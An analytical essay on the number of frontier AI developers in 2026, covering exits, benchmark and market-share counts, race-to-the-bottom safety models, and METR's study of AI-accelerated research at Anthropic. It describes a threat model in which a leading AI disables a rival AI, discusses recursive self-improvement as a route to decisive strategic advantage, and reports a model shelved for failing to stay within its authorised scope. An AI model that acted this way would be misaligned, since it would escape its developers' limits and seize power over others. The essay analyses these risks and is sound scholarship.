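To show how common exits have been, the list below covers fifteen well-known companies in North America, Europe and China whose main business was building general-purpose AI. By 1 January 2024, each had released a language model it had trained from scratch and had at least $100 million in funding. The list may miss one or two other companies that met these conditions. It leaves out the technology giants because they can keep a weak project going for years.

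| Position in late 2026 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Training, but behind | Cohere, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, xAI, Zhipu | 7 |
| Team largely or partly absorbed | Adept, Character.AI, Inflection | 3 |
| Stopped training large models | 01.AI, Aleph Alpha, Baichuan | 3 |

The line between the first two rows is debatable, especially for xAI and Moonshot, but the line between the second and third is fairly clear. Nine of the 15 are still training large models and six are not. (Aleph Alpha stopped before Cohere agreed to take it over, so the takeover didn't remove another developer.)

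Microsoft supplied the CMA's list of chatbots in 2024, before anyone knew which companies would survive, so the list offers a rough check. Seven specialist or technology companies had trained the main models behind those chatbots and could plausibly compete with the best: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Character.AI. Five are still training such models. This survival rate is slightly higher, partly because the list includes Google.

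At least two companies have met the same conditions since the start of 2024: Thinking Machines Lab and StepFun, a Shanghai startup that released its first models in 2024. Six exits and two entries leave 11 companies, a net loss of four. Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop have the money but had not released a model by early December. If all three release general-purpose models of their own, the net loss will shrink to one. Among the giants, Xiaomi has entered, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent are still training models.

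### Has consolidation begun?

The record gives some support to the view that it has. Six of the 15 companies have exited, a high rate for such a well-funded group, and only two newcomers have produced models. The exits also strengthened the largest technology companies. Suleyman now leads Microsoft's effort to build its own frontier models, and Amazon put Luan in charge of a new research lab together with Pieter Abbeel, whom it had hired in a similar deal with the robotics startup Covariant.

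But the exits happened early. None of the nine remaining companies has stopped training since Baichuan changed course, even though training has become much more expensive. This fits better with a screening of developers in 2024 than with rising costs removing them one after another. Investors had seen GPT-4's success by then, but only a few developers had much revenue. The survivors could later raise far larger sums.

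Researchers absorbed by a large company can also leave again. TMTPost reports that two of Gemini's original technical leaders had left to start companies by August 2026, two years after Google paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought Shazeer back to work on Gemini. Two of Adept's original founders, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, had already left to start Essential AI. A large company can't easily stop the researchers it hires from founding rivals when investors are offering them a billion dollars.

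Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He has also argued that a few firms already control the data, computing and distribution that AI depends on, according to PYMNTS.

The railroads are a reasonable precedent for consolidation among AI developers. After the Panic of 1873, bankers and the owners of stronger lines reorganised and combined the weaker ones, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track (Kshirsagar, 2025, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). An AI developer would be even easier to absorb than a railroad, because the buyer would mainly want its researchers, and the deals of 2024 showed how to hire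 them in a few days without waiting for a regulator's permission.

By November 2026 a bust had come to look like a real possibility. The Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in one week as technology shares fell, erasing its gains for the year, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investor newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below the price at which the company had just sold them.

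The giants might not be well placed to buy, though. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, notes that the shares of the companies building the largest data centres had fallen 27% from their peak and that insuring AI companies' bonds against default had become much more expensive. Four of those companies were already spending almost all the cash their operations produced. A licence-and-hire deal for a small startup would still be affordable, but buying a company the size of OpenAI might not be. Regulators would also find such a purchase much harder to dismiss as unimportant than the loss of Pi.

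Open-weight models would survive a bust too. Kshirsagar suggests that later innovators could build on them, much as farmers kept using the tracks of bankrupt railroads.

The best reply to Wheeler so far is that new companies are still raising money. Discovery Loop closed its first large round in December, after the worst of the November fall. But its investors may have decided earlier, and startups with famous teams would be the last to struggle for funding. The much larger round that Thinking Machines was discussing before the fall is a harder test, because the company already has a model on the market and investors can see how far behind it is.

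## How many developers are at or near the frontier in late 2026

At least 18 of the developers described so far were still training general-purpose models in late 2026. Far fewer could plausibly take the lead, and published counts of those range from two to more than six. The counts differ mainly because people use different rules for whom to include. The table applies four rules to the same nine developers.

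| Developer | Trained a model with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025 | Within 10 points of the top on Epoch AI's index, June 2026 | In the top ten by user votes, October 2026 | Took first place on LMArena or the Intelligence Index since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
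| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Only Anthropic and Google pass all four. DeepSeek passes none, even though R1 shook the stock market in January 2025.

### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that might pose systemic risks. The list dates from June 2025 and still had 33 models in late November 2026, three of which generate video. The 33 models came from 12 developers: the six in the table, plus ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of them.

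The rule counts Aramco, which is not a serious rival to Anthropic, and Inflection, which lost its team to Microsoft in 2024. It also excludes some strong developers, such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4 Pro, 3% below the threshold, but the estimates aren't nearly precise enough for that difference to matter. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. In a check against models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably, but not certainly, below the threshold.

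A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach every year. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier for Thinking Machines' Inkling, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Inkling probably passed that threshold, and Epoch AI's rough estimate puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max above it too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have needed only 16 trillion training tokens to reach it, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Adding these three developers brings the total to about 15. Epoch AI has warned that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to raise them over time or deal with a large number of models.

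Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would instead exclude OpenAI and Google, which is clearly wrong. Only Anthropic and xAI reach that level in Epoch AI's published estimates. GPT-5 falls short at 6.6 × 10^25, and Google's recent models have no estimate. xAI's example suggests that compute is a poor guide to capability. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out nine months later and scored higher on Epoch AI's index.

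### Counting by distance from the best score

A more direct rule compares what the models can do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. The number of developers near the top depended heavily on the cutoff.

| Maximum distance from the top | Developers in the list of nine | Who the wider cutoff adds |
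|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 7 points | 4 | Google, Meta |
| 10 points | 7 | Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot |
| 15 points | 9 | DeepSeek, xAI |

OpenAI took six and a half months to get from GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5, to GPT-5.5 Pro. A developer ten points behind was therefore about half a year behind OpenAI. Ten points seems a reasonable cutoff for "near the frontier", though the exact number is arbitrary. Moonshot is within the cutoff by about a tenth of a point, but Epoch AI's confidence interval for its score runs from 148.6 to 158.0.

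User votes put the developers even closer together. In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall ranking on Arena, the site formerly called LMArena, with 1,525 points, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 27th with 1,478. Arena uses a rating system like the one in chess, in which a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

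1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The first model led the 27th by 47 points, so voters comparing the two would have preferred the first 57% of the time. At least seven developers, including Xiaomi, had a model within 50 points of the top.

OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten that week. The overall ranking reflects what voters like more than what OpenAI can build, since people often vote on short answers to everyday questions. In Arena's separate coding ranking, OpenAI placed eighth and ninth, just ahead of Moonshot.

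### The revised Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in the autumn of 2026, partly to rely more on private tests. A developer can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its model's score. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the share of private tests in each version up to 4.3, along with the scores of two American models. The version 5 scores come from Tom's Hardware.

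| Version | Share of private tests | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 20% | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 40% | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 45% | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | More than 45% planned | 49 | 57 |

Version 5 also widened the open-weight gap from 3 points to 12. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models more closely to public tests, but the new version also tests different abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One of the most heavily weighted tests has 91 tasks from simulated business projects, and a model can take up to 500 turns on each. If closed models are better at long tasks, a test like this will widen the gap even if nobody has trained on the old questions.

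Of the two American models in the table, both closed and from leading developers, Fable 5.1 went from 5 points ahead of Astra to 8 points behind it. That 13-point swing is larger than the 9-point increase in the open-weight gap, so I wouldn't treat the increase as strong evidence that open-weight developers had gamed the old tests. Epoch AI's own index shows an average open-weight gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

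### The standings after the November releases

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 59 in late October. Meta's Muse Wonder, at 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 or 47, were well behind. Three of these developers are at or near the frontier if the cutoff is 10 points below the top score, four if it is 15 and five if it is 20.

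The effort setting can also change the count. If developers must score within 12 points of the top score to be counted, Meta misses the cutoff when the top score is 65. It qualifies if Fable 5.2 is run one effort setting lower, because the leaders then tie at 62, as Mowshowitz lists them.

The order among the first three also depends on the test, and each developer leads on something that customers might care about. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a software engineering test, while Carbon beat Fable by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points more than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).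 Those two scores are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

### Counting the developers that have led

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also taken turns at first place on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led in January 2026 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Anthropic took over in early February and Google later that month (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Anthropic was ahead again by August, when Claude Opus 5 had 63 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced this result with a minor update to the index.

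Counting from the start of 2024 adds xAI because of Grok 3. By June 2026, xAI was 12 points behind on Epoch AI's index, so this rule can include a developer long after it has fallen behind.

The choice of index also affects which developers appear to lead. Epoch AI lists eight models that set a new record on its index between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI made six of them, and Google and Anthropic made one each. Anthropic led the Intelligence Index for part of the same period, so someone who used only Epoch's list might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had hardly any competition.

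### Counting by market share

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration without requiring a cutoff. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, so four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which here is four. If one firm had 70% and the other three had 10% each, the index would be 5,200, and the market would be about as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal-sized firms.

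Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of 1,149 for the use of frontier models on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19% of usage, and each of the others had less than 16%. This is as concentrated as a market of 8.7 equal firms, and well below 1,800, above which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. For the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, he reports an index of about 490, or roughly 20 equal firms.

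The usage figure is probably too low for the market as a whole, as Akimitsu partly acknowledges. OpenRouter is one service that attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT or buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared share of the small providers that OpenRouter groups together, which makes the index a lower bound. If they had 10% between them, the correction would add at most 100 points, which would reduce the number of equal firms from 8.7 to 8.0.

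The field looks much more concentrated when measured by revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue and OpenAI earned $10 billion, before any adjustment for differences in their accounting. If nobody else sold models, the index would be about 5,300, equivalent to 1.9 equal-sized firms. Google and others also sell models, but they would have needed at least $31 billion in combined revenue that quarter, more than Anthropic and OpenAI together, to bring the index down to 1,149.

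The production figure of 490 is a poor guide to the number of rivals at the very top because it counts releases. Akimitsu's sample has 164 "frontier models" for 2025, or about three a week, and nobody thinks the lead in capability changed hands that often. A developer's flagship counts the same as a small, cheap version of an older model. Between mid-February and mid-May 2026, for example, Alibaba released at least six models that appear in Epoch AI's table, while Anthropic's main public releases were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both Anthropic models scored higher than all six of Alibaba's, but a count of releases would give Alibaba three times Anthropic's weight.

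The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68, although no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. The counts are better evidence that hardly any other country is competing. Akimitsu's country-level concentration index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to going from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models.

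### Two firms or six

In *AI*, a newsletter article from late November, Parekh (2026) called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Their best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index. He put each company's value at about $1.2 trillion and Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion, and said OpenAI's was heading towards $70 billion.

This rule requires a developer both to match the best model and to be an enormous AI business in its own right. Google can't meet the business requirement, however good Gemini is, because its models have no market valuation separate from Alphabet's. A tight cutoff on capability can also exclude Google. After the November releases, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within 3 points of the top score on the Intelligence Index, but Google was within 6 and had been first a few weeks earlier.

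Big Technology wrote in July that there might eventually be "six or more frontier AI developers instead of two or three". Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Moonshot had all released competitive models within eight days. Adding them to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives six. This count includes any developer whose model can compete with a leader's on some important tasks, preferably for less money. SpaceX's Grok 4.5, for instance, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 at coding and cost less than half as much.

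But Anthropic had a better model than Opus 4.8. Fable 5, released a month before Big Technology's article, scored nearly three points higher on Epoch AI's index. So although the rule is a good way to count the companies that can push down prices, it is a bad way to count those that might get far ahead. The best count of those is three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another four to six developers were roughly half a year behind the leaders in mid-2026.

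### Models that nobody outside can count

These counts mostly exclude models that developers have kept private or given only to selected customers. Google first offered Carbon only to people defending computer systems, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. Safe Superintelligence has no reported release, so counts based on released models exclude it regardless of what it has built.

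In November, OpenAI published a chart of its base models' loss on internal data, including a model it has not released. Parekh reads the values as about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the unreleased model. By this measure, the unreleased model improves on GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra improves on GPT-6 Astra.

There are still three developers at the top if Anthropic and Google have unreleased models that are equally good, but there may be only one if they don't. Anthropic and Google could not settle the question by publishing the same kind of chart, because each developer measures loss on its own data and the results can't be compared across companies.

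## What a larger number of rivals does to a lead

Three developers take turns in the lead and another four to six are about half a year behind, so it seems unlikely that any of them could get far ahead. Simple arithmetic supports this, but its assumptions might fail just when a lead became most valuable.

### How long until the second project arrives

Suppose each of *n* projects reaches a goal, such as AGI, at an independent random time, and that these times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. An exponential distribution has no memory, so a project that hasn't reached the goal after three years still has an average of five to go. When the first project gets there, each of the other *n* − 1 therefore faces a fresh five-year wait. The expected time until the fastest of them arrives is

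5 / (*n* − 1) years

The chance that the first project stays alone for more than two years is e^(−2(*n* − 1)/5), which also falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Projects | Expected lead | Chance of a lead longer than two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 45% |
| 6 | 1 year | 14% |
| 10 | 7 months | 3% |

Adding a third project shortens the expected lead a lot, but adding a tenth shortens it by less than a month. Weak projects also matter little. Ten projects that each need 50 years on average to catch up shorten the lead only about as much as one that needs five, so most of the 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey would barely have affected it.

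### When more rivals don't narrow the gap

A lead in capability can behave differently from a lead in time. If each project's capability on a given day is a random number, with all values between 0 and 100 equally likely, *n* projects divide that range into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The expected gap between the best and the second best is therefore 100/(*n* + 1), which is about 33 points for two projects and 14 for six.

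This result depends on capability having an upper bound. If there is no bound and high values become rarer at an exponential rate, extra projects raise the best and second-best scores by the same amount on average, so the expected gap stays constant. If high values become rarer more slowly than that, the expected gap grows. Wealth works roughly this way, since the gap between the two richest people is usually much larger in a country than in a village.

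The table compares the three cases, scaled so that the expected gap between two projects is always 10 points. In the heavy-tailed case, a project with twice the capability is four times as rare.

| Projects | Evenly spread | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 10 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 21 |

It is hard to tell which column describes AI, because a handful of index scores is too few to show the shape of a distribution, and a test with a maximum score makes capability look bounded even if it isn't. If every developer is close to what the available chips and known methods allow, the first column is probably about right. The third column is more plausible if rare discoveries multiply each other's effects.

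Whether the gap grows as more rivals enter also depends on the units. The logarithm of a heavy-tailed quantity like the one in the table has an exponential tail, so the gap between the same rivals could grow on the original scale but stay constant on the logarithmic scale.

### Shared suppliers, methods and staff

Real rivals aren't independent, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and depend on a few chip suppliers. Suppose the five-year average consists of four years waiting for a discovery that spreads to everyone immediately, followed by each project's own work, which takes a random time averaging one year. The expected lead is then 1/(*n* − 1) years. For three projects that is six months, down from two and a half years. This looks more like the recent record, in which several companies have released similar models within weeks of each other.

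But projects that depend on the same things can stop at the same time. If each of six projects had an independent 20% chance of having to halt for a year, the chance of all six halting together would be less than one in 10,000. If the only possible cause were the closure of a chip factory that supplied them all, the chance would be 20%. Such a halt would delay everyone without giving anybody a lead. A halt that affected only some projects could widen the gap. The November limits on renting chips to Chinese companies might do this.

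Theft could shorten a lead too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, points out that several projects give a thief several security systems to try to breach. A single merged project could spend more on security, but it would also be a more attractive target. The note concludes that the overall effect on theft is unclear.

### What a close race does to safety

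*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between AI teams affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (completely safe). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

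For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winner's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice.

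If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If everyone knows everything, the leader's choice depends on *Δ*, its lead in capability over the second team:

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, again up to a maximum of 1

The leader takes just enough risk that the second team has nothing to gain by taking more to overtake it. A leader with a small lead therefore builds a dangerous AI. In every version, the most capable team wins, as it would have if all the teams had been equally careful, but the race makes that team less safe.

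The following table shows the chance of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Here both extra teams and extra information make disaster more likely. Lower enmity makes it less likely; with six teams and full information, halving the enmity *e* reduces the risk from 72% to 50%. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 10, for instance, going from two teams to six reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against five others than against one.

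The effect of extra teams also depends on the assumption that capabilities are evenly distributed. With full information, more teams are dangerous because they shrink the gap *Δ*. If capability had an exponential tail, the gap wouldn't shrink and the risk would be the same for two teams as for six. The model also covers only a single race with one prize, whereas real developers release AI systems repeatedly and can correct some mistakes. Its percentages are useful for comparisons but not as forecasts.

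Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Participants in an experiment risk far less than a company does, but the result suggests that a field with many followers could be dangerous even if its leader is careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models why a follower might be tempted to ignore safety. Teams have to complete a number of development steps, and those that ignore safety save money and move faster. A team moving 1.5 times as fast would finish a 30-month project in 20 months.

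*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study developers' speed rather than their precautions. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes that three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and takes both figures from another group's scenario. In the model, a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

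Gan finds that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on that number. If each developer instead adds its own danger, each may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In the earlier model, by contrast, teams learned how close their rivals were, but this information didn't help them catch up.

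Merging projects would reduce this kind of racing, but it would make the remaining leader more powerful. Forethought argues that pooling Western computing could increase the American lead over China and leave more time for safety work, though China might respond by speeding up. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because no competing Western project would be left to limit the merged project's power.

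### How a short lead could become a large one

The main objection to relying on many rivals is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. In Gan's 18-month scenario, progress accelerates so much that capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months. A rival that followed the same path three months later would be halfway there when the leader finished. Having ten such rivals instead of one would not narrow the gap.

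A difference in computing could have a similar effect. By Gan's formulas, a developer that started with the leader but had half as much research computing would finish after 22 months, four months after the leader. But when the leader finished, the slower developer would have covered 44% of the distance. More rivals help if they make it likely that one is very close behind, but even a rival one month behind would have covered only about three-quarters of the distance.

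Whether such a gap would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with it. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considered a case in which the first powerful AI tries to disable the second. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out its attack, and defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack six and the defence three, the first AI almost certainly succeeds. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, its chance of success is about 0.3%. The length of the takeoff does not affect the calculation, because both AIs go through it.

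Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a larger number of projects to shorten the lag between the leader and its rivals, and sudden jumps in capability to lengthen it. An attacker with several rivals would also have to divide its resources to defeat them all. Their model assumes AIs that pursue power on their own, but the same inequality could apply to a government or company using an AI it controls.

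Bostrom thought a front-runner was most likely to win in a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slower one could also produce a winner. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast, with progress spread among many projects. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

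At that speed, a lead of four months to three years would be worth 30 years of industrial progress. In the 30 years from 1915 to 1945, air forces went from flying biplanes to flying their first jets. Secrecy could help the leader keep that advantage.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that lags would stay the same length. If AI also helped followers copy ten times as fast, a one-year lag would shrink to about five weeks and give the leader no more advantage than a year does now. Faster progress helps a leader only if copying speeds up less than invention does.

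### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

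Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year they had made as much progress as in the previous two. METR estimated from this and other evidence that progress was about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup, Channel NewsAsia reports. If so, without that help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. People were still in charge of the research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described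 early signs of such contributions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data, according to The Indian Express. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to want investors to believe its research was accelerating, but the finding also made its safety policy harder to satisfy.

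The benchmark result is fairly sensitive to how one does the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic might partly have been catching up, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-off jump from a much larger training run, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

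According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair point, but the more important reasons are mostly in the part that nobody else can read. The study also covers only well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about messier work such as deciding which research to pursue.

Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, and it said in its August risk report that it remained below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that they carried little risk of catastrophe. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in its share-sale filing that it had crossed the threshold.

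### Could rivals keep up?

If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate for a year while its rivals stayed at the old rate, it would gain almost 11 months of old-rate progress on them. At 1.4 times, it would gain about five months. Its lead over OpenAI in late November was three points on the Intelligence Index, which doesn't look like the result of a large speed-up at Anthropic alone.

The simplest explanation is that rivals have sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which several developers have. OpenAI also set most of the records on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and June 2026, when Anthropic's progress was accelerating. If every developer uses AI for research, a faster pace doesn't have to change their order. But as the pace increases,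 a delay of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability, so rivals have to keep shortening their delays to stay equally close.

Findings may also leak. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that full disclosure risked giving them "a roadmap". Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would work for others. Departing staff could take some of those methods to rivals, and rivals could copy some of the resulting abilities through distillation. Still, the redactions show that a developer can keep important findings private for a while. If it did so for six months while progressing at double speed, its rivals would be missing what used to be a year of progress.

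McCandlish thinks publishing methods would increase the risk by speeding everyone up. In Gan's model, complete sharing slows developers down because it removes the chance of winning. But the model assumes that everyone publishes everything at once, and a company that published its methods while others kept theirs secret would not get that benefit.

Computing for experiments could limit any speed-up from AI. An AI might write an experiment's code in a minute, but the experiment may still take a week to run. If running experiments took half of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous would only double its speed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI did make part of the work 12 times faster and overall progress doubled, that part would be about 55% of the work.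 Self-reports are unreliable, but such a large difference between individual productivity and overall progress suggests that something else is holding the research back.

METR saw no evidence that data, computing power for experiments or training, or a lack of better methods would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. It changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz is more worried, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

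A shortage of computing power for experiments wouldn't necessarily keep rivals close to the leader, because it would slow developers with fewer chips even more than it slowed the leader. In Gan's baseline, four times as much research computing doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability, so extra chips still speed up progress, but with diminishing returns.

### When OpenAI held back a model

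In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, providing a small test of what happens when one leading developer stops. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, and Google and then Anthropic took first place on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's existing flagship was two points behind Google's new one, and the flagship that replaced it in November came a close second to Anthropic's. OpenAI therefore lost some time in first place by skipping a flagship, but it didn't fall far behind.

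This fits the view that when rivals are close, one competitor's short delay doesn't give anyone else a lasting lead. It also fits Gan's finding that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In that model, when one developer slows down, the others slow down only partly. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace on 12 September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Yet three of those four companies released flagship models in the following ten weeks.

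The test is weak because models take months to train, so OpenAI's rivals had probably done most of the work on theirs before they heard about its decision. A delay of several weeks also matters less while people still direct most of the research than it might once AI systems direct it. And although OpenAI withheld the model from customers, its own researchers may have kept using it.
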